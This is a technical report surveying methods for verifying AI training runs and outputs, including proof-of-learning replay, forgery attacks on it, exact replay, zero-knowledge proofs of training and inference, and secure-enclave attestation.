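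Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences between runs grow. Jia and colleagues measured this growth for ResNet-20 as a fraction of the distance between two separately trained models. When they repeated single steps from saved checkpoints, the largest error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, the error was 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings meant to remove randomness reduced the error to 0.569 but did not reduce it similarly for the larger ResNet-50.

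Training a fresh model from the same recipe would be no better as a check. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starting weights reach different and equally valid results, so there is no single correct answer to compare with. Short segments replayed from a saved state can be checked, because an honest replay lands close to the reported checkpoint. The verifier has to set the tolerance δ above the noise of an honest replay and well below the distance between unrelated models.

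### Choosing which segments to check

Replaying every segment would cost about as much as the original training, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose a transcript has 100 segments, of which 20 are false, and the verifier picks 10 at random. The chance of missing all the false ones is:

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

The verifier would thus be fooled about 9.5 per cent of the time. Checking 19 segments would bring that below 1 per cent. But if only one segment were false, checking 10 would miss it 90 per cent of the time, and the verifier would have to replay 95 segments for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a lie that runs through much of the training than a brief one.

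In proof-of-learning, the verifier checks the segments of each epoch (one full pass through the training data) in which the weights changed most, rather than segments chosen at random. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training changes the weights in small steps, while a fabricated transcript would probably contain a jump. This check takes little compute and can catch a careless forgery, but a careful forger knows in advance which segments the verifier will choose.

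*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records before the auditor draws any random numbers, so it cannot alter them once it knows which steps will be checked. The auditor then ranks all the steps by how unusual their reported losses and weight changes look, and takes most of the sample from the top 15 per cent and the rest from the other steps.

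How well this works depends on what the company did wrong. In test runs on a model with seven billion weights, the top-ranked 15 per cent of steps included 9 of the 15 at which the researchers had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 at which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two learning-rate cases but raised it by 38 per cent for skipped updates. The savings are somewhat overstated, because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check.

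### Accepted proofs that cost less than training

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a proof would take at least as much computing as training the model honestly. They supported this by analysing several ways of cheating, but did not rule out others. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied membership inference) reported producing accepted proofs with less computing than honest training.

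Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including all seven designers of the original protocol, re-examined that result in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the earlier fakes either could not be reproduced or depended on lenient settings that a verifier could easily tighten. They also produced new fakes that passed under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation.

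The method relied on the false assumption that a segment within the tolerance must have come from honest training. A verifier has to allow for some noise, but nobody understands how noise affects training precisely enough to say how much tolerance is safe. The rule of checking the largest updates was another weakness, because a prover could influence which segments the verifier would examine.

There is also no theory of when the scheme would be secure. Its security depends on it being hard for someone who already has the finished weights to construct a believable training history for them. Fang and colleagues showed that proving this would require solving open problems in learning theory, although they knew of no practical attack that exploited this gap. They concluded that a provably robust version must wait for a better understanding of deep learning, and suggested commitments made before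 training as a promising direction.

Passing the 2021 checks is therefore weak evidence that a transcript is genuine if a determined liar might have produced it. Failing them still suggests that the transcript is false, provided the verifier has measured the noise properly, because a genuine transcript should pass.

### A proof of training data

For questions of provenance, the original protocol also had the wrong target. It counted a fake as a problem only if it cost less than honest training. A company that wanted to hide its use of pirated books might happily spend more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter standard, which they call a proof of training data. It has two conditions:

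- If the prover reports the dataset that really produced the weights, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- If the prover reports any other dataset, the verifier rejects with high probability, however much feasible computing went into the false transcript.

They do not claim to have met this standard. They offer a set of tests that make lying harder, beginning with a restriction on how the prover may train. The prover hashes every document d₁ to dₙ, adds a random number r, and hashes the whole list to get a seed:

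s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document produces a different seed and an unrelated order, so a prover cannot choose the starting weights or the order to support a false claim about the training run. It can only try other values of r, without control over the weights and order each one produces.

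The next test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of an example d at a checkpoint W as:

M(d, W) = average loss on examples held out of training − loss on d

They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. They found the same pattern in published Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The pattern was weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

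This is much easier than determining whether a company used a particular author's book, because Choi and colleagues' verifier can average over thousands of documents and has checkpoints from just before and just after the model saw them. The verifier also only has to run the model, which takes less compute than training it. With a sample of 1 per cent of the data, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training run, not counting any segments the verifier then replays.

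In simulations on GPT-2, the memorisation pattern broke down visibly when a transcript contained checkpoints that had not come from the claimed training. The tests could also detect when the prover had trained on less data than it reported, even if only 5 per cent of a segment was missing.

Undisclosed extra data was harder to find. A verifier cannot test a model's memory of documents they don't know about, so they have to rely on replay. Replay exposed additions as small as 5 per cent of a segment when the added material was computer code, which differs from the web pages in the rest of the dataset. But the verifier has to pick the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a modest addition to a few segments. They also list copyright violations and hidden backdoors among the things their method cannot yet detect.

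A commitment to a dataset doesn't prove that the developer used the listed data, or that it used nothing else. The replay method does a fair job of showing the first, but it rules out only large amounts of unlisted data. For scale, a novel of 130,000 tokens would fill about a quarter of one of the 18,000 batches in the GPT-2 run.

The method also requires the prover to know all its data before training begins, or at least before each large stage. This excludes reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training.

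### Data forging and its re-evaluation

A data forgery is a transcript that pairs a model's real checkpoints with training data that did not produce them. A company could use one to deny training on someone's medical records, or to claim that it had removed their influence from the model. Several papers reported forgeries with small replay errors, and some readers concluded that no transcript could establish what data a model was trained on.

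Those papers had not established whether the errors were small compared with ordinary hardware noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four models, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and replayed each run ten times, sometimes on a different chip. With ordinary 32-bit numbers on the same type of chip, the distance between the original and replayed weights was at most about one millionth.

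| Forged part of a batch | Number format | Forgery's error compared with honest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Every example | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Every example | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same size to 10 times as large, at its closest |

A verifier who sets the tolerance at the measured level of noise would therefore reject the known forgeries of whole batches. This improves on the earlier position and requires only careful measurement.

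The last row is less reassuring because it concerns the case that matters to a single author or patient, and because it involves bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for language models. The forgeries of single examples were inconsistent, with far larger errors at some stages of training than at others. That helps the verifier when a model trains on the same example in every epoch, since the forger has to succeed each time, but many language models train on most of their documents only once.

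The tolerance is also hard to set because numerical noise varies between chips. If a verifier measured noise of 10⁻⁸ on its own RTX 4090 chip and used that as the limit, it would reject an honest run from a Tesla V100, for which Suliman and colleagues observed differences of up to 10⁻⁶. An earlier paper by Baluta and colleagues recommended allowing no error. Suliman and colleagues agree that this is possible with the original hardware, software and random seeds, but consider it unrealistic without them.

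Their results do not show that proof-of-learning can withstand the fakes that Fang and colleagues produced, which were of another kind, and they do not rule out better forgeries. Suliman and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding a different, valid batch with exactly the same effect on the weights is computationally infeasible, even for quite simple models.

### Making replay exact

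Most of these difficulties come from the tolerance. If an honest replay matched the reported checkpoint bit for bit, the verifier could compare two hashes and treat any difference as a failure. To get an exact match, researchers have tried recording the rounding, imitating the original chip, and training with software that gives the same results on any hardware.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, controlled rounding to reproduce training runs on different types of chip. The trainer computes with more precision than the finished model needs and rounds after each operation, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally, a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip would round it up and another down. The trainer logs the direction in these cases, and the auditor copies it. They exactly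 reproduced the full training of ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of a 117-million-weight GPT-2 across three types of NVIDIA chip.

The logs take up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, so one pass through a text of only 1.1 million tokens would generate roughly 40 gigabytes. The auditor used the logs to correct only about 20 values per step, but nobody could predict which values would need correcting.

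In this scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run, so it makes sense only when a client already suspects something, but disputes are easy to judge. Trainer and auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, like the one in a transparency log, and compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds of comparison, and a judge then reruns only the stretch of training just before that checkpoint.

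Badash and colleagues' approach doesn't require changing the original training run. They worked out how the matrix-multiplication units in three generations of NVIDIA chips order and round their sums, and wrote software that does the same on an ordinary processor. The software matched the chips on every multiplication they tested, including those of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. An auditor would need to know which chip the developer used. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of training, but the team has not replayed a complete training run this way.

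Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, did replace the software. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about a month. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order, even across machines, and the order of the training data does not depend on the number of chips. Anyone can therefore repeat any of the 80,957 steps on a single consumer computer and get identical bits, whether it has an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or only an ordinary processor. Gensyn has published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps gave the same results.

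This exactness made training about five times slower than it would have been with well-tuned conventional software, and nearly seven times slower once the hashing of every step is included. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used a tenth as much data as the Allen Institute used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B, and its model scores lower on average in standard tests (25.4 against 31.9).

Xia and colleagues had much lower overhead because they required the auditor to use the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. They replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. In a separate trial on a 7-billion-weight model, they planted three faults in a run of 100 steps. The auditor's random sample included one of them, a false report of how much the weights had changed, and the auditor rejected it. Training had taken 363 seconds, and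 the audit took about 145 seconds before it stopped at the fault.

| | What the researchers reproduced exactly | Hardware the auditor can use | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Full training at 23 million weights; fine-tuning at 117 million | Any of three NVIDIA chips | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus large logs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Steps of a full pretraining run at 1.61 billion weights | NVIDIA or Apple chips, or ordinary processors | About 5 times the training time |
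| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning steps at 7 to 14 billion weights | The trainer's type of chip, with the same software | 1.13 to 1.5 times the training time, at 7 billion weights |

As of early December 2026, the largest model in a published exact replay appears to be Qwen2.5-14B. The replay covered 300 steps of fine-tuning, which changed only a small adapter and left the 14 billion original weights fixed. For pretraining, where most disputes about books and articles arise, the largest example appears to be Gensyn's, which used a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

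Exact replay removes the room for error that the fakes and forgeries relied on, but auditors who replay only a sample of steps can still miss a false one. As Xia and colleagues note, a false step need not disturb the ones after it, because each later step can be a correct calculation from an altered starting point. If one of Gensyn's 80,957 steps were false and volunteers replayed 1,000 at random, they would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many independent auditors will together cover the whole run. The published data would account for everything that went into the model only if every step were checked.

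### What the verifier gets to see

All these methods require the prover to show the verifier training data and weights. Gensyn had decided to publish everything, so it lost nothing by doing this. Disclosure is probably a bigger obstacle than the computation required for a company whose weights are its main asset and whose dataset may contain private or licensed material.

Jia and colleagues tried to limit the exposure by having the prover publish only hashes of the data and reveal a batch when the verifier asks for it. How much that protects depends on the number of epochs, E. If the verifier checks a fraction c of each epoch, the share of the dataset it can expect to see is:

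1 − (1 − c)ᴱ

Checking 1 per cent of a training run shows the verifier 1 per cent of the data if the model is a language model trained for a single epoch. The same rate of checking would reveal about 87 per cent of the data over the 200 epochs that Jia and colleagues used for their image classifiers. The verifier also receives checkpoints, and one taken late in training may be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

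Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The prover would hand over hashes in advance and bring the data and weights only to that cluster. Other researchers are working on mathematical proofs that keep the transcript hidden, or on training inside protected hardware. Srivastava and colleagues concede that their scheme works only with auditors to whom the trainer is willing to show the model. Without one of these protections, a company with secret weights can therefore choose its own auditor.

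## Can training be proved without showing the data or weights?

Zero-knowledge proofs could, in principle, let a company prove how it trained a model without revealing the training data or weights, so it would not need an auditor it trusts with them. The company would publish a file that anyone with a computer could check. Cryptographers worked out the theory in the 1980s but have applied it to training neural networks only in the past few years, and producing the proofs still takes a great deal of computation.

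### Turning a training step into equations

The prover starts by publishing commitments to the training data and the starting weights. It then rewrites the training program as constraints, which are equations made of additions and multiplications that all hold only if every calculation was correct. Take a toy model with one weight, w, that predicts y by multiplying w by x. With a squared error and a learning rate of 1/4, one training step becomes:

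prediction: a = w × x  
error: e = a − y  
gradient: g = 2 × e × x  
update: 4 × (w − w′) = g

If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, the prediction is 6, the error 1, the gradient 4 and the new weight w′ is 2. The prover has to show that it knows numbers that satisfy all four equations and match its commitments, without revealing the numbers.

A real training step involves billions of such equations, and checking them one by one would take as long as the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual shortcut, called sumcheck. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Sumcheck lets a verifier confirm a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial and the verifier tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials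 of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false polynomial will almost certainly fail the test.

Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The prover can also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of its own earlier messages. Anyone can then check the finished proof, even years later, without exchanging messages with the prover.

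To cover a whole run, the prover must join the steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) does this by folding, in which a later proof also establishes that the earlier ones were valid. The verifier checks only the last proof, which stays short however long the run was.

### Soundness and zero knowledge

Soundness protects the verifier because the prover has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes if the committed data, starting weights and settings do not lead to the committed final weights. A sound proof of the whole run covers every step exactly, whereas replay usually checks a sample of steps. If the run also began from random weights, the proof rules out any undeclared documents, while replay could rule out only large amounts of them.

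Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets by ensuring that a program without access to them could generate a transcript that no feasible test would distinguish from a real one. In *zkLoRA* by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), the secrets are the model's weights, the training examples and all the intermediate values. Zero knowledge usually doesn't hide the model's architecture, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic tools for AI by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026).

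Both guarantees depend on assumptions. The commitments in *zkLoRA* rely on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, though commitments built from hashes would probably remain secure. The constraints also have to describe the calculation correctly. Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime number, so large values wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that without limits on the size of every value, a wrong calculation could satisfy the constraints.

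### From ten million weights to thirteen billion

The earliest practical proofs of training, published in 2023, covered logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about a thousand weights. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extended such proofs to neural networks with millions of weights. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) proved full training iterations on VGG-11, an image classifier. The table shows the resources required by Kaizen and ZKAudit, another system from 2024, as collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

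| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | One training iteration | 882 s | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | One training iteration | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| zkLoRA (2025) | OPT-13B, 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step on one example | 249 s | 233 MB of commitments | 3.73 s |
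| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Size not reported | One fine-tuning step; the final proof covers the run | 17 to 31 s per step | 4 to 6 MB for the final proof | Under 0.2 s for the final proof |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a 10,000-iteration training run would take 102 days for a model that was tiny by the standards of 2024.

As of early December 2026, the largest training step with a published zero-knowledge proof appears to be the one in *zkLoRA*. The jump from 10 million weights to 13 billion is a smaller advance than it looks, because Liao and colleagues froze the original model and trained only a small adapter. The proof still has to cover the forward and backward calculation through the whole model, but only the adapter's weights change. They timed single steps and did not fold them into a proof of a complete run. Akgül and colleagues report a folded proof, but its speed is hard to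 judge without knowing the size of the model.

### How much longer does proving take than training?

Xia and colleagues estimate that a *zkLoRA* step takes about 1,000 times as long to prove as to run, so the 249-second proof for OPT-13B covers about a quarter of a second of ordinary fine-tuning. A run of 1,000 such steps would take about four minutes to carry out and nearly three days to prove on one chip. These figures exclude the commitments, which took another 554 seconds. If the prover had to repeat all of them at every step, the total would be about nine days. The true figure is probably in between, because the prover needs to commit to the frozen weights only once.

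Proving pretraining is much less practical. Gensyn's 1.61-billion-weight model took about a month to train on 48 chips, but ordinary software would have needed only about four days. Multiplying the time for ordinary software by 1,000 gives almost twelve years on the same chips.

This assumes that the ratio for adapter fine-tuning also holds for pretraining, which is probably optimistic because pretraining changes every weight. It also assumes the same ratio for large batches. *zkLoRA* trained on one example at a time, which uses an ordinary chip inefficiently, so the ratio to efficient training may be higher. More chips would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

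Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving training takes so many computing resources. AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a seven-billion-weight model, these values took up 2.9 terabytes in total, and the work fits on a single chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

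### Proofs of single answers

The same methods can prove that a committed model produced a particular answer, which requires only a forward pass and no weight updates. Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a leading system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one pass through the seven-billion-weight Llama 2. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model normally, and infeasible for large models.

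That judgement is out of date, because Solberg's Sable can prove a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Across Sable's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

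Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token, and the proofs are about 18.8 megabytes. Its standard proof checks only one token of a reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same prompt.

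Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between chips. A company that serves the original model therefore can't use these proofs for its actual answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, although its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

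Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking random samples of the original calculation instead. This brings back the tolerances that exact proofs avoid. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

### Proving a test score

If a company can prove one answer, it can prove a score by proving the answers to a whole test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that does this for many kinds of model:

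1. Convert the model into constraints, and publish a hash of its weights.
2. Run the model on the test in the ordinary way.
3. Prove each answer, with the same weight hash in every proof.
4. Bundle the proofs, or make a further proof that all of them are valid and that the score was added up correctly.

The result shows that a model with a given hash reaches a given accuracy on a given dataset. If the last step produces a bundle of proofs, outsiders can also see every answer the model gave. A rival could use those answers to train a copy, but a researcher could also use them to find that a face-recognition system with a good average score does badly on darker faces. A single proof of the score prevents both uses because it hides the individual answers.

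South and colleagues demonstrated their system on small models, including a small language model. The tests were also public, so a company could train its model on the questions and then produce a valid proof of an excellent score.

Liang and colleagues address this problem by having the company commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the test material. They estimate that proving the result for one 512-token sequence would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. A 1,000-question test of the 13-billion-weight model would therefore take about 36 hours to prove on one chip. Checking each proof would take less than half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated these figures by adding up timings for separate operations on artificial inputs, and have not timed a complete proof of a real model.

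*zkLLMPoT* proves nothing about how the company trained the model, although its title calls it a "proof of training". One suggested use is to prove how well the model predicts a particular text, as a sign that the model may have trained on that text. The score would be reliable, but as evidence of training it would be as weak as any other membership test on a single document. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading such a certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance or safety.

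ZKAudit links the two kinds of claim. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the company commits to its data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions about either with further proofs. For example, it could prove that no document in its training data matched a certain novel, without showing the auditor the data.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

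Even if proofs cost nothing, they would establish only that a calculation was correct for the chosen inputs.

The data may not be what the company says it is. Akgül and colleagues include licences in their commitment, and a proof can show that the training followed rules based on those licences. The proof would still pass if a licence label were wrong, and secrecy makes such errors harder to find, because outsiders who might recognise a pirated novel never see the data. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about web data. Cryptography can show which website supplied a weather report, but not whether the report was accurate. If copyright owners signed their documents, the company could prove in zero knowledge that it had checked all the signatures.

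The proof also covers only the run that the company chose to present. If an earlier model generated some of the training documents, the proof does not cover that model's own training data. A company can also train many models and publish a proof only for the one with the best test score. Suppose it trains 20 models, each of which would get 70 per cent of questions right in the long run. On a 100-question test, the best of the 20 would typically score about 78 or 79. The proof would be correct, but the advertised score would be misleading. To prevent this, someone would have to make the company register every training run in advance and have a way to detect unregistered ones.

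In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal from June, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that if the trainer produces all the commitments, they could be consistent with one another and still describe a computation that never took place on the trainer's machines. They would therefore have an auditor install a device that records the traffic between computers during the run, to provide evidence of the computation that mathematics alone cannot.

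Finally, the model that customers use may not be the one in the proof. South and colleagues suggest letting a customer challenge the company to prove that a particular answer came from a model with the published hash. The company can answer immediately and produce the proof later, and random challenges would make regular substitution risky. Each successful challenge covers only one answer, though, and a compressed copy of the model would have a different hash. Balan and colleagues observed in 2025 that nobody had linked all the stages, from raw data to final answer, and that still seems to be true.

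### Will proofs become cheap enough?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are the most optimistic. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving frontier training would multiply its cost about 500,000 times, but argue that this increase comes from the current approach rather than a basic limit. In their design, the company records hashes of its intermediate calculations during training and later proves only the steps that an auditor selects at random. They expect this to add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, and think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months.

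The 2 to 10 per cent figure cannot be compared with the 1,000 times figure for *zkLoRA* because it leaves out the work of making the proofs. The design saves work largely by checking only a sample, so a short false stretch could go unnoticed, as it can with replay. It has not been built and comes with a list of 13 open problems. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models such as Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token.

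Proving every step of a frontier training run looks unrealistic for some time. Even if the proof took only about 50 times the computation of the training itself, as Sable's proofs of answers do relative to producing the answers, a $100 million run would cost about $5 billion to prove. Proving fine-tuning is more promising. A $100 job would cost about $100,000 to prove at today's ratio and $5,000 at Sable's, which a hospital or a bank might sometimes pay.

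Better chips for generating proofs could help, but Xia and colleagues found that only three of the 20 accelerator designs they reviewed had been tested on machine learning. Speeding up one part of the calculation also tends to make another part the bottleneck.

The main alternative is to run the training in a secure enclave and have the chip sign a report of what it loaded. Allen and colleagues call this highly efficient and suitable where users can accept its assumptions about the hardware and its operator. Song objects that it moves trust to the chip maker's keys and software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doubt that rival governments would rely on a few companies' chips, and they expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years. Akgül and colleagues would use proofs to check the arithmetic and enclaves to control access to the data.

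## What can a secure enclave attest, and where has it failed?

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the computer's operator. Training a model inside one takes far less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models with about 40 billion weights on a server with eight graphics chips (GPUs). Turning on the protection made training 11 to 13 per cent slower in two set-ups and 24 per cent slower in a third, which used 8-bit numbers. Running a finished model was only 1 to 3 per cent slower with well-configured software, but could be 30 to 40 per cent slower with the software as shipped. But the verifier has to trust the chips, their makers and often whoever has physical possession of the machine.

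### One attestation from start to finish

Intel's older SGX enclaves each protect a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Whoever runs the physical server controls all the other software on it but should not be able to read or alter the virtual machine's memory.

Suppose Firm B claims that it made model 7b20 by fine-tuning Lab A's model 4c93 on a licensed collection of legal documents. An enclave lets it offer more than its own signed statement. The steps below follow a protocol for Intel's TDX that Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, designed for large models:

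1. Firm B's server loads a disk image containing the training program. Before the program starts, Intel's trusted software hashes the image. This hash is the measurement.
2. The customer sends a request with a fresh random number, the challenge.
3. The program fine-tunes the model and hashes the parent model, tokenizer, settings, data and result.
4. The program hands these hashes and the challenge to the processor, which adds the measurement and a check code that only this processor can compute.
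5. A special Intel enclave confirms the check code and signs the contents. Intel calls the signed result a quote.

The customer can now verify the quote. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes three checks. The signature must lead through a chain of certificates to the chip's maker, the measurement must match a value the customer trusts, and the random number must be fresh, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The customer then compares the remaining hashes. The values here are invented and shortened:

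| Item in the quote | Value | What the customer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the training program | e41d | A hash computed from the published program |
| Challenge | 58210 | The number the customer sent |
| Parent model | 4c93 | Lab A's signed manifest |
| Dataset | 0b6e | A hash from the owner of the legal documents |
| Finished model | 7b20 | The files Firm B delivered |

Intel's hardware and trusted software measured only the program. The program itself supplied the hashes of the models and data, so the customer can trust those hashes only if they know what the program does. A different program could write the hash 4c93 into the report without opening any model, but its measurement would be different.

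Others can check the same quote later without contacting the machine, but Firm B cannot get one for a training run done outside an enclave.

### Joining the processor to an NVIDIA chip

Large models need GPUs, which are outside the processor's enclave. NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode for its GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how this mode works from drivers, patents and experiments, because NVIDIA leaves many of the details undocumented.

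Each of these GPUs leaves the factory with a unique secret fused into the silicon. At start-up, the GPU combines the secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. Software inside the protected virtual machine then checks the GPU:

1. It collects five certificates that link the signing key to NVIDIA. It replaces the last one with its own stored copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one.
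2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It requests the GPU's report, which has 64 records of firmware and settings, and checks the signature.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values and compares them with the report. A GPU with any mismatch fails.

The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine also establish a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it, because their data crosses connections that the server's operator can inspect. In the protocol of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the processor's quote also covers the GPU's evidence. If Firm B used a GPU without the protection, that evidence would be missing.

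A customer who relies on the combined quote trusts Intel or AMD for the processor, and NVIDIA for the GPU, its firmware, the reference values and the list of revoked certificates. The processor matters most, because the GPU's confidential mode does not work without a processor enclave. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected work on many servers, calls the processor the "trust anchor". Gu and colleagues point out that compromising the protected virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

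They also found weaknesses in the connection between the two and reported them to NVIDIA. The system encrypted commands but left some of the accompanying control data exposed. A hostile operator could observe some activity and might partly undermine the integrity of the work. They could not determine how well the system protected data for CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs, because the code is closed.

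### Signed entries for a model's history

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that lists a model's training data, settings and test scores. Readers normally have to take it on trust. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, proposed "property cards" in which an enclave signs each entry. Their system produces four main kinds:

- A training entry binds the finished model to its architecture, dataset and settings.
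- An accuracy entry binds a model to a test set and a score.
- A dataset entry binds a dataset to a statistic, such as the ratio of women to men in it.
- An answer entry binds a model to one input and the resulting output.

The entries identify models and data by hash, so readers can link one entry to another. If a training entry and an accuracy entry contain the same model hash, the model trained on the dataset in the first entry is the one that received the score in the second.

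Making the entries added at most 0.32 per cent to training time and 0.35 per cent to the time for accuracy tests. It added between 39 and 3,955 per cent to the time for single answers, because an attestation takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model answered in less than one millisecond. An enclave can reduce this overhead by attesting its own signing key once and using that key to sign every answer. Duddu and colleagues report a remaining overhead of 0.17 to 1.17 per cent, but their timings give 17 to 117 per cent, so they seem to have printed ratios as percentages.

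These figures exclude the overhead of using the enclave itself. The largest model had fewer than 15 million weights, and the team used no GPUs.

PAL\*M extends the idea to language models on an H100. Their datasets are often too large for the enclave's memory, so they stay on a disk that Firm B controls. Firm B could present a licensed document for hashing and substitute another when training begins. To prevent this, the program hashes each record as it reads it for training. Training usually reads records in random order, though, and an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would be different for every order. The system therefore multiplies the records' hashes together:

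H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here d₁ to dₙ are the records, the numbers beside them are their positions in the dataset, and q is a very large prime. Suppose three records have hash values 5, 7 and 11, and q is 101. The product is 385 in any order, and dividing it by 101 leaves a remainder of 82. If Firm B replaced the second record with one whose hash value is 8, the remainder would be 36. Including the positions prevents Firm B from supplying record 2 when the program requests record 1. A dataset's owner would probably publish an ordinary hash, so the system can also sign an entry confirming that the ordinary hash and this one describe the same data.

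The table shows how long several jobs took inside an enclave, with and without the signed entries. When a job used a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

| Job | Without entries | With entries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a statistic on BookCorpus, a collection of novels | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with an adapter | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
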